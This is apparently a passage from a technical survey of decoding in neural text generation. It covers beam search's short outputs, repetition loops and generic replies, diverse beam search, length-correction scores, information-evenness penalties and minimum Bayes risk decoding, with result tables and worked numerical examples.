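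Studies of overall vocabulary have had mixed results. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (Jon, 2024) reviews several that found a poorer vocabulary in machine translations than in human ones, but also a comparison in which news translation systems from 2019 matched human translators. In one English–Slovenian study, the machine translations had the richer vocabulary, but much of the apparent richness came from errors and inconsistencies, so a higher variety score can be a sign of worse translation.

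### Loops in open-ended text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents and had it continue each for up to 200 tokens. The table compares the results with human text. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%.

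| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% |

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. That mean was 0.68 for beam search outputs and 0.08 for human text. People regularly choose words to which the model assigns a low probability. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a basic property of language, since people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way would not solve the problem.

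A search for probable text favours loops because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. After a few repetitions, each further token barely lowers the probability of the whole sequence. This resembles the pattern Cohen and Beck describe, in which an improbable beginning leads to a long run of highly probable tokens.

Wider beams produced fewer repetitive loops, but largely because the outputs got shorter. The number of different three-word sequences stayed about the same at every width, far below that of human text. When prompted with a news item about unicorns that speak English, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over at width 32, and stopped without writing anything at widths of 64 and above.

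The Zipf coefficient, which describes how quickly word frequency falls from the most common word to rarer ones, does not detect the repetition. It was 0.94 for the beam outputs and 0.93 for human text, even though more than a quarter of the beam outputs ended in a loop.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search. This may be why figures for repetitive loops in current models under beam search are hard to find.

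### Making a translation task more open

Researchers mostly reported short outputs in translation and repetitive loops in stories, which suggested that loops might replace short outputs as a task became more open-ended. But translation and story models also differ in size, training data and output length. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, removed these differences by turning a translation task into an open-ended one in steps.

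One experiment used German–English and Chinese–English translations of TED talks. It shortened each source sentence from the end, keeping 100%, 90%, 80% and so on down to nothing, but left the English translation complete. A separate model of the same design was trained for each level. The less of the source a model is given, the more English sentences could be correct.

With complete source sentences, the beam outputs had almost exactly as much repetition as the human translations. Repetition increased steadily as the source sentences were cut shorter. For example, one talk has a sentence that mentions a child born in New Delhi. Given only the first tenth of that sentence, a beam of width 4 returned "a child" eight times in a row.

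The length errors also increased as the task became more open, which Riley and Chiang had not expected. Outputs were far too short with wide beams and far too long with greedy search. Short outputs had therefore not been replaced by repetitive ones. Riley and Chiang suggest that story researchers seldom report short outputs because they usually sample instead of using beam search, or because their models are trained on longer texts.

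Random samples had neither fault. At every level, their repetition matched that of the human translations and their length was close to it.

Riley and Chiang point out that a very simple model produces both faults. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.06, the end token 0.05 and every other word less, whatever the context. The empty output has a probability of 0.05. Any other output contains at least one word and the end token, so its probability is at most 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003. Exact search returns the empty output, while greedy search repeats "the" forever because "the" is always slightly more probable than the end token. Riley and Chiang suggest that their trained models may still make too little use of context.

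The faults don't depend only on how widely a model spreads its probability. Label smoothing also spreads probability more widely, but it had almost no effect on the length or repetition of beam outputs. However, Shi and colleagues found that smoothing made wide beams do more harm at a width of 512, and Liang and colleagues found the same at a width of 200.

### Generic replies

A reply can be fluent, of normal length and free of loops but still uninformative. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles and searched with a beam of width 200. The top-ranked reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". For the last question, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, while "Twenty-five" had −1.64. Because these are per-token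 averages, the difference doesn't come from summing over more tokens.

The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is high for a single phrase but still a small share. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) argues that the phrase succeeds because dull replies are all dull in the same way, while interesting ones differ from one another. Yoshida and colleagues similarly argue that empty outputs, though rare, always take the same form and so can be more probable than any one of many different good outputs.

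On Twitter conversations, Li, Galley and colleagues measured a distinct-2 of 0.107 for the standard model's replies and 0.148 with greedy search. Distinct-2 rose to 0.270 when they reordered the replies in the beam's list using a second model, which estimates how probable the user's message is given the reply. "I don't know" fits almost any message, so the reordering does little to raise its rank. The search had already found more specific replies, but the original model had ranked them too low.

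### Finding the cause of a difference

Comparing beam outputs with human references shows that they differ, but not whether the search, the model or the training data causes the difference. Random samples help separate these causes because they come from the same model without a search for probable outputs. In experiments by Eikema and Aziz and by Riley and Chiang, the samples had roughly the right length and word statistics. The models had therefore learned these properties of the data fairly well, and the differences came from selecting highly probable outputs.

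Holtzman and colleagues considered whether search errors might explain the dull beam outputs. If so, the beam must have missed better texts with even higher probabilities. The human continuations aren't such texts, since the model assigns them much lower probabilities than the beam's own outputs, but other good texts with high probabilities could still exist.

When random samples lack variety too, the cause may lie in training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much sampled answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. Further training on reasoning examples reduced this variety by 62% compared with the base model, while a change in the sampling settings alone reduced it by 11%. Someone comparing beam outputs from such a model with human text could easily mistake uniformity caused by training for an effect of the search.

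Differing from the human references isn't always a fault. In the study by Wiher and colleagues, human raters scored beam search summaries and dialogue replies higher than the human-written references. For stories, they rated beam search below random sampling.

### Why the outputs of one beam are alike

The k outputs of a beam search may each be good, but they often differ only slightly. At each step, the search keeps the k highest-scoring hypotheses, even if they all begin the same way. A beginning that scores slightly higher than the others can therefore fill the whole beam once it has enough continuations.

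In an invented example with a beam width of 4, the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.2, or one of many rare tokens that share the rest. After A or B, there are two possible tokens at every step, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

| Step | Hypotheses beginning with A | Hypotheses beginning with B | Places held by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36; 0.24 | 0.12; 0.08 | 2 and 2 |
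| 3 | 0.216; 0.144; 0.144; 0.096 | 0.072; 0.048; 0.048; 0.032 | 4 and 0 |

At step 3, A has four continuations that are each more probable than any continuation of B. From then on, every output begins with A, although the model gives B a probability of one fifth. Random sampling would produce an output beginning with B about once in five draws.

This can happen again at later tokens, until all the surviving candidates differ only near the end. In one beam that Ni'mah and colleagues examined, over 80% of the phrases began with the word "internet".

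Beam search's concentration on a narrow range of highly probable texts is useful for some purposes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses beam search to look for text that a model has memorised from its training data. A continuation that the model ranks near the top at most steps is very likely to stay in the beam.

Shared beginnings also waste computation. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) examined a search that keeps several candidate solutions to a problem and found that the candidates shared 25% to 50% of their generated tokens, with more overlap on easier problems. These candidates include randomly sampled tokens, so the figure doesn't apply directly to ordinary beam search.

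For very short answers, random sampling produces more duplicates than beam search. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. When the answers were short, 30% to 50% of them were duplicates. Beam search never returns the same token sequence twice, so its ten candidates covered more of the possible answers. Fadeeva and colleagues estimated the model's confidence from the agreement among candidates, and beam search gave better estimates than sampling on six question-answering datasets.

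Similar outputs are a disadvantage when another program will choose the best one. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (Cheng, Züfle and colleagues, 2024) compared 128 translations from one beam with 200 random samples, which were drawn without using any token whose probability was below 2%. Both sets were scored with CometKiwi, a trained metric that needs no reference translation. The beam's translations overlapped heavily. They scored higher on average than the samples, but the best of them scored lower than the best sample.

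A more varied list has more very bad and very good translations, but only the best one matters here. The samples also had an advantage because there were more of them, although about 22 of the 200 were duplicates. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a preliminary experiment and don't give the scores for the beam search list, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Diverse beam search

Diverse beam search makes the outputs differ by dividing the beam into groups. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, have the groups take turns at each step. The first group carries out an ordinary step of beam search. Each later group does the same, but with a penalty on tokens that earlier groups have just chosen:

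score = log-probability − λ × (number of times earlier groups chose this token at this step)

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. In an invented example with λ = 0.5 and three groups of one hypothesis each, the possible first tokens are "a", "the" and "two", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15.

| Token | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 | Score in group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
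| a | −0.69 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| the | −1.05 | −1.05 | −1.55 |
| two | −1.90 | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| Chosen | a | the | a |

The second group chooses "the" because of the penalty on "a". The third group returns to "a", since both common tokens now carry the same penalty and "two" is still too improbable. The third group can still diverge from the first at the next token. A larger λ would force more variety, but Vijayakumar and colleagues found that very large values led to ungrammatical outputs.

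No penalty applies to the first group, so the most probable output on the final list is at least as probable as the result of an ordinary beam search with that group's width. This guarantee is weak in the setting they mostly used, where each group holds one hypothesis, because the output is only guaranteed to be at least as probable as that of greedy search.

With a total width of 20, the method raised the score for distinct four-word sequences from 5.67 to 13.44 on captions for COCO, a standard set of photographs. The added variety improved the best of the 20 captions only slightly, from 27.34 to 28.09 on SPICE, a metric that compares the meaning of captions. The best of 20 English–French translations also improved little, from 18.44 to 18.77 BLEU.

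People preferred the captions from diverse beam search to those from standard beam search about 60% of the time. The two methods did equally well on simple images, such as a close-up of a cat, but people chose diverse beam search 84% of the time for the most complex images. Complex images can have many good descriptions, so a set of similar captions leaves more out.

Forcing variety also reduced search errors. On another set of images, PASCAL-50S, the most probable caption found by diverse beam search had an average log-probability of −6.53, compared with −6.91 for ordinary beam search of the same width. The ordinary beam had filled its places with near-copies and missed more probable captions.

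*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) selects the hypotheses at each step as a set, weighing their probabilities against their similarity to one another. In translation, it gave more varied sets than ordinary beam search with little loss of BLEU.

Neither approach makes a single output less repetitive, because both compare outputs with one another. In the story experiment by Wiher and colleagues, diverse beam search produced stories of 918 tokens on average, and 97.8% of them ended in a loop. Its sets of outputs were more varied than those of ordinary beam search but much less varied than random samples.

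## Changing the score or the goal of the search

If wide beams harm translations mainly by returning outputs that are too short, correcting the length should remove most of the harm. Researchers can test this by changing only the score that ranks the outputs, without retraining the model. Some also question whether a search should look for the most probable output at all.

### Three corrections for length

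Three corrections are common. In the formulas, s is the log-probability of an output and m is its number of tokens.

| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| Length normalisation | s / m^α |
| Google's 2016 length penalty | s / ((5 + m) / (5 + 1))^α |
| Word reward | s + γ × m |

With α = 1, length normalisation gives the average log-probability per token, and with α = 0 it leaves the score unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the range for α. Google's formula adds 5 to the length, so its divisor grows more slowly. The word reward adds a constant γ to the score for every token.

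Suppose a 3-token output has a log-probability of −3.0 and a 6-token output has −4.5.

| Score | 3 tokens | 6 tokens | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −3.0 | −4.5 | Short |
| Length normalisation, α = 1 | −1.0 | −0.75 | Long |
| Length normalisation, α = 0.6 | −1.55 | −1.54 | Long |
| Google's penalty, α = 0.6 | −2.52 | −3.13 | Short |
| Word reward, γ = 0.6 | −1.2 | −0.9 | Long |

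With an exponent of 0.6, the long output narrowly wins under length normalisation but clearly loses under Google's formula, where it would need an exponent of about 1.3 to win. Readers therefore need to know the formula to interpret an exponent. Many programs call the exponent the "length penalty", although raising it favours longer outputs. Kasai and colleagues used a length penalty of 1 for XSum and 2 for CNN/DailyMail, following the summarisation model's original settings.

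A reward of 0.6 per token has the same effect as multiplying every token's probability by about 1.8. A much smaller reward is enough in the ten-token model from "What can be proved about beam search", where the empty output has a log-probability of −4.61 and the best sentence has −5.11. With a reward of 0.06 per token, beam search returns that sentence at every beam width.

### How much of the harm a tuned reward removes

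Murray and Chiang set the reward automatically. They translate about 1,000 sentences that the model did not see in training, compare the lengths with those of the references, and update the reward:

γ ← γ + η × (reference length − output length)

Here η controls the size of each step. The reward grows when the outputs are too short and shrinks when they are too long. For German–English, tuning took seven minutes at beam width 10 but almost 18 hours at width 75.

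The next table gives BLEU for their Russian–English system, with the length ratio in brackets.

| Score | Width 10 | Width 150 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 24.9 (0.90) | 22.5 (0.81) | 3.7 (0.31) |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 (0.96) | 26.3 (0.97) | 25.3 (1.02) |
| Tuned word reward | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.5 (0.98) | 25.7 (1.02) |

Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered BLEU by 21.2 points with the plain score and by 0.8 with the tuned reward, so the reward removed about 96% of the loss. Length normalisation did almost as well. These results are strong evidence that short outputs caused most of the loss in this system. At width 1,000, the plain score produced empty outputs for 37.3% of the sentences. Shortness can't explain the remaining 0.8 points, because the outputs with the reward were slightly longer than the references.

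Breaking the results down by sentence length gives a second check. On references of at most ten words, BLEU fell by less than 2 points at width 1,000 with the plain score. The corrections slightly lowered BLEU on the shortest sentences.

A correction can also be unnecessary. At width 10, the English–French system already produced outputs 3% longer than the references, and the plain score did slightly better than the tuned reward (25.8 against 25.5). At width 200, the tuned reward did better (25.5 against 24.3). The best reward at width 10 was 0.35 for English–French but 1.20 for French–English, although the two systems had the same design and training data, so a reward copied from another system may do harm.

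### When it is safe to stop

Under the plain score, no output can score higher than a partial output it begins with. Huang, Zhao and Ma (2018), in *When to Finish?*, use this to stop the search early. Their program keeps the best complete output found so far and stops once no partial output in the beam scores higher. They call the result optimal "modulo beam size", meaning that continuing the same beam could not produce anything better. The most probable output may still have dropped out of the beam earlier.

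Length corrections break this rule because an added token can raise the score. With a reward of 0.6 per token, a token with a log-probability of −0.2 raises the score by 0.4, and any token with a probability above about 0.55 raises it. Under length normalisation, the score rises whenever the next token is more probable than the average so far. For example, a partial output of three tokens with a total log-probability of −3.6 averages −1.2. If three more tokens add −0.2 each, the average rises to −0.7. A search that stopped when a complete output led with an average of −1.0 would have missed this longer output.

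An unlimited word reward offers no safe stopping point unless the program also limits the length, since a long enough output could always collect more reward. Huang and colleagues therefore pay the reward only up to an expected length l:

score = s + r × min(l, m)

For Chinese–English, l is 1.27 times the source length, the average ratio in the development data. A partial output with log-probability s cannot score more than s + r × l, because its log-probability can only fall and its total reward can't exceed r × l. The search can stop when the best complete output reaches that limit.

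Suppose l is 10 and r is 1.2, so the largest possible reward is 12. A complete output of nine tokens with a log-probability of −8 scores −8 + 10.8 = 2.8. If the best partial output has a log-probability of −9.5, it can reach at most −9.5 + 12 = 2.5, so the search can stop. At −9.0, it could still reach 3.0, so the search must continue. This upper bound is an admissible estimate in the sense of Hart and colleagues, since it never underestimates the score a partial output could reach.

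On the development set, the bounded reward raised BLEU from 32.2 to 34.7 and the length ratio from 0.88 to 0.97, and the best beam width rose from 4 to 15. The guarantee itself seems to matter less for quality, since on the test set the bounded reward scored 30.6 BLEU and an ordinary word reward without the guarantee scored 30.4. Length normalisation scored 30.1.

Length normalisation also has a safe stopping rule if outputs have a maximum length R. The average log-probability per token of a partial output with log-probability s can't rise above s/R. If s is −12 and R is 20 tokens, for example, the average can be at most −0.6. Yang, Huang and Ma used their predicted length as the maximum, so the guarantee covers only outputs up to that length.

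### Predicting the right length

Length normalisation doesn't aim at any particular length, and it may leave translations too short. It brought the length ratio to 0.96 in Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system but only to 0.88 in the Chinese–English system of Yang, Huang and Ma. Yang, Huang and Ma therefore trained a small network to predict the translation's length from the source sentence, and used the prediction in two scores that need no tuned reward.

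The first, the bounded adaptive reward, pays each output, at every step up to the predicted length, the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the beam at that step. An average token then costs nothing, and only tokens less probable than the average lower the score. The second, BP-Norm, adds the logarithm of BLEU's brevity penalty to the average log-probability per token:

score = min(0, 1 − L/m) + s/m

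Here L is the predicted length. When L is 10, an 8-token output loses 0.25, so its average log-probability must be 0.25 higher than that of a full-length output to tie with it.

The table gives test results. Except in the first row, they are averages over beam widths of 39 to 41.

| Score | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, width 5 | 32.9 | 0.87 |
| Length normalisation | 34.3 | 0.88 |
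| Google's penalties | 34.4 | 0.88 |
| Length normalisation, safe stopping | 35.1 | 0.91 |
| Bounded reward of Huang and colleagues | 36.0 | 0.98 |
| Bounded adaptive reward | 36.2 | 0.98 |
| BP-Norm | 36.2 | 0.99 |

Yang, Huang and Ma report a gain of 2.0 BLEU over length normalisation. Almost half of it comes from the safe stopping rule, which also helps length normalisation. The earlier bounded reward was only about 0.2 points behind, so the main advantage of the new scores is that they don't require tuning a reward.

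### Faults that length corrections miss

Some bad outputs are about as long as good ones, so dividing the scores by length leaves their order unchanged. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a translation model that copies its input with a probability of one in a billion. If the tokens of the best translation have an average probability of 0.5, the copy becomes more probable than the translation at about 30 tokens. Adjusting scores by token count can also overcorrect for length, as it did for LBR's product titles with forced tokens.

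Researchers disagree about whether correcting the score for length repairs the model. Stahlberg and Byrne think length normalisation gives translations of about the right length without repairing the model. In their tests, exact search with length normalisation scored slightly below a plain narrow beam. Murray and Chiang also think the fault lies in the model, but they treat the word reward as a repair. In their view, it turns a model that assigns probabilities token by token into one that scores whole outputs, and tuning the reward is a brief second stage of training.

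The best support for repairing the model comes from training experiments. With SCONES, exact search did almost as well as a narrow beam. The main objection is Yoshida and colleagues' calculation that, because of noise, even a model that fits its data perfectly can give its highest probability to an empty output or a copy. SCONES doesn't refute this, because it succeeds by no longer estimating the probability of each output.

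### Searching among acceptable outputs

Yoshida and colleagues still search for a highly probable output, but only among those with a required property, such as a given length. The evidence in "Exact search: what the models' most probable outputs are" supports this approach for short outputs, since the most probable short outputs of a fixed length were nearly always fluent. With the translation and story models, banning empty outputs did not lead to another fault, such as endless repetition, though that had seemed possible.

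At realistic lengths, the evidence comes from comparing beam search guided by a classifier with beam search that simply forces the target length. At width 20, with the reference length as the target, the guided search found the more probable translation for 50.3% of sentences and the forced search for 29.3%. At width 200, the guided search still found more probable translations with better BLEURT scores, though with slightly lower BLEU.

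Someone still has to specify what counts as acceptable. Length is easy to specify, but a useful translation system would also have to predict the right length. Copies, placeholders and repeated prompts each need a further condition or a classifier trained to detect them. If the classifier is as broad as the one for LLaMA-7B, it may be mainly responsible for the quality of the chosen output.

### Evenly spread information

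Meister, Cotterell and Vieira ask instead why narrow beams work so well. In *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, they look for a goal that beam search achieves exactly. They start from the surprisal of each token, which is its negative log-probability, and subtract a penalty from the log-probability of the whole output:

score = log P(y | x) − λ × R(y)

For greedy search, the penalty R is the sum of the squared differences between each token's surprisal and that of the most probable token at the same step. As the penalty's weight λ grows without limit, the best output under this score is provably the one greedy search returns. A similar penalty on sets of outputs gives beam search. The theorem alone explains little, because the penalty directly measures departures from greedy search's choices.

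Meister, Cotterell and Vieira connect the penalty to the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that speakers who can choose between several ways of saying something prefer the one that spreads information more evenly. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional "that" signals a relative clause, so "you" does not have to both signal the clause and begin its content. Meister, Cotterell and Vieira suggest that narrow beams produce good text partly because they avoid sudden jumps in surprisal.

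An empty output is an extreme case of such a jump. In the German–English example from "Training experiments on the cause of short outputs", label smoothing gave the empty output a log-probability of −9.4 and a 20-word translation −10.2. If the penalty is the sum of squared surprisals multiplied by λ = 0.02, the empty output's single surprisal of 9.4 lowers its score to about −11.2. The translation's score falls only to about −10.3 if its surprisal is spread evenly over 21 tokens, so it now scores higher than the empty output.

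They tested several penalties on translation models. With exact search, a stronger greedy penalty brought BLEU close to that of the best beam, and translations with more even surprisals scored higher. With the penalties, widening the beam barely lowered BLEU. The table gives BLEU on 1,000 English–French sentences.

| Score | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 36.4 | 36.3 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
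| Length normalisation | 36.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 35.1 |
| Evenness penalties combined | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 36.4 |

Meister, Cotterell and Vieira call length corrections a patch, because quality still falls with wider beams despite these corrections. But length normalisation reduced the loss in quality between beam widths 5 and 500 from 21.8 points to 0.9, which also supports Murray and Chiang's explanation. The evenness penalties reduced it further, to 0.3.

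Evenness may not be what helps. The greedy and squared penalties performed best at large beam widths, and both directly penalize very improbable tokens, much like Cohen and Beck's ban on large discrepancies. The two penalties that measure evenness most purely, based on the variance of the surprisals and the differences between neighbouring ones, performed worst. An empty output has only one surprisal, so its variance is zero and it counts as perfectly even. The hypothesis is also about different ways of expressing the same content, and an empty output expresses none. The account fits translation better than open-ended text such as stories, where a repetitive loop is plainly bad even though its surprisals are low and very even.

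### Choosing the output most like the others

Eikema and Aziz argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that decoding shouldn't aim for the mode, the model's most probable output. The mode can still have a very low probability and be unlike the model's other outputs, so a short mode doesn't show that the model underestimates length. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random samples for each test input and found that empty outputs were rare. Depending on the language pair, 2.8% to 33.3% of inputs had at least one empty sample, and those inputs had about 1.2 empty samples on average.

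They also criticize beam search for using a "non-admissible heuristic". By Hart and colleagues' definition, its zero estimate of the remaining cost is admissible, and the search loses the guarantee of finding the best-scoring output because it discards hypotheses by rank. Their practical complaint still holds, since the search can discard good translations before scoring their later tokens.

Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate most similar to the model's other outputs. It needs a utility function u, usually a translation metric, that measures how well a candidate h would score if another output were the reference:

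1. Draw S random samples y₁ … y_S from the model.
2. Treat each distinct sample as a candidate h.
3. Calculate its average score against all samples: (1/S) × Σ u(yᵢ, h).
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

In an invented example, the four samples are "the cat sat down", "the cat sat", "a cat sat down" and an empty output. The utility between two outputs is twice the number of words they share divided by their total number of words, and it is 1 if they are identical.

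| Candidate | Scores against the four samples, in order | Average |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat down | 1; 0.86; 0.75; 0 | 0.65 |
| the cat sat | 0.86; 1; 0.57; 0 | 0.61 |
| a cat sat down | 0.75; 0.57; 1; 0 | 0.58 |
| (empty) | 0; 0; 0; 1 | 0.25 |

Each sample came up once, so frequency can't distinguish them. The empty output scores low because it doesn't resemble the other samples. Searching for the most probable output is a special case of the same rule, with a utility of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Eikema and Aziz point out that nobody evaluates translations by exact match, because a sentence has many good translations.

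They tested the method with 30 samples and METEOR as the utility. The table gives METEOR scores on the test sets.

| Direction | Beam search | Beam search, label smoothing | Minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 34.9 | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| German–English | 39.4 | 39.6 | 37.3 |
| English–Nepali | 31.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Nepali–English | 17.2 | 19.2 | 16.6 |
| English–Sinhala | 30.3 | 31.8 | 34.8 |
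| Sinhala–English | 18.4 | 20.0 | 17.7 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding did better only when translating into Nepali and Sinhala. The samples did contain better translations, because choosing the best of the 30 by comparing them with the human reference would have beaten the unsmoothed beam search in every direction. More samples might help, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, from 900 for 30 samples to over a million for 1,024. *MBRS* (Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024), a software library for the method, includes faster variants that combine or skip comparisons.

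### Scores that rise because the search optimises them

That experiment used METEOR both to choose and to grade the translations, which favours minimum Bayes risk decoding. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) examine this problem, which they call metric interference, in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They drew 20 candidates for each sentence from Tower-v2 7B, a language model specialised in translation, and selected among them with different metrics. The table gives scores for English–Chinese, where the effect was strongest.

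| Method | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 87.2 | 72.9 | 44.5 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 40.2 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 39.1 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEU | 87.2 | 72.8 | 44.3 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised COMET by 1.2 points but lowered BLEU by more than 4. Selecting with BLEURT raised BLEURT but lowered COMET and BLEU. In the three other translation directions tested, COMET and BLEURT each improved when the other was used for selection. Evaluating with a different trained metric isn't a reliable solution, because these metrics are often trained on similar data and share biases.

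Comparisons with human ratings showed a similar inflation of COMET scores. Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people did prefer translations chosen this way to greedy ones, but the metric used to choose the translations can't measure how large the gain is.

Deguchi and colleagues found the same conflict on English–German. Compared with a beam of width 256, selecting among 1,024 samples with BLEU raised BLEU from 25.1 to 25.6 but lowered COMET from 77.3 to 75.2. Showing that minimum Bayes risk decoding beats beam search therefore requires human ratings, or at least metrics unrelated to the one used for selection.

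### Search in large language models

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared search and sampling on general language models. The researchers tried beam widths of 4 and 8 and chose the best settings of each method for each dataset. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B without instruction training. Temperature sampling at a low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. MAUVE, used for the continuations of news articles, measures how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing.

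| Task and measure | Greedy | Beam | Temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, BLEU | 28.8 | 30.1 | 28.6 |
| English–German, BLEU | 22.6 | 24.0 | 22.6 |
| Chinese–English, BLEU | 19.4 | 20.1 | 19.3 |
| English–Chinese, BLEU | 15.2 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| XSum summaries, ROUGE-L | 27.2 | 21.9 | 27.1 |
| School mathematics, % correct | 13.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| News continuations, MAUVE | 40.1 | 41.3 | 95.4 |

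Beam search was best for mathematics and three of the four translation directions, much worse for summaries, and useless for open-ended text, where its outputs were repetitive. Sampling closely matched greedy search on several tasks, partly because the temperatures were tuned and the best were often as low as 0.1 or 0.2, which makes sampling nearly greedy.

The choice of method mattered less for models trained to follow instructions, and less still for larger ones. On the mathematics questions, the standard deviation across methods was 23% of the average score for the 7B model, 6% for its chat version and 2% for the 70B chat version. The 70B chat model solved 50.9% of the problems with beam search and 51.9% with greedy search. This is probably because the chat models spread their probability over fewer next tokens, so a search has fewer likely tokens to choose from.

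Combining samples helped more than beam search on mathematics. The most common final answer among 20 samples from the 7B chat model was correct for up to 37.8% of problems, compared with 28.8% for beam search. Choosing the most common answer is minimum Bayes risk decoding where the utility is 1 if two samples have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. It takes more computation than beam search because the model has to write 20 full answers.

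Results for translation with large language models are mixed. *Effective Self-Mining of In-Context Examples for Unsupervised Machine Translation with LLMs* (2024) found that beam search and random sampling scored comparably, and chose sampling because it was faster. Hirak and colleagues cite the Llama results as evidence that beam search is the best choice for translation, although beam search did worse than greedy search on English–Chinese.

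When people do use beam search on these models, they usually keep it narrow. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, recommends widths of 2 to 5. Memory is another reason to avoid wide beams. Cheng and colleagues ran out of memory on long sentences when they tried to collect 128 translations from a single beam. Sampling can avoid this problem because samples can be drawn in smaller batches.
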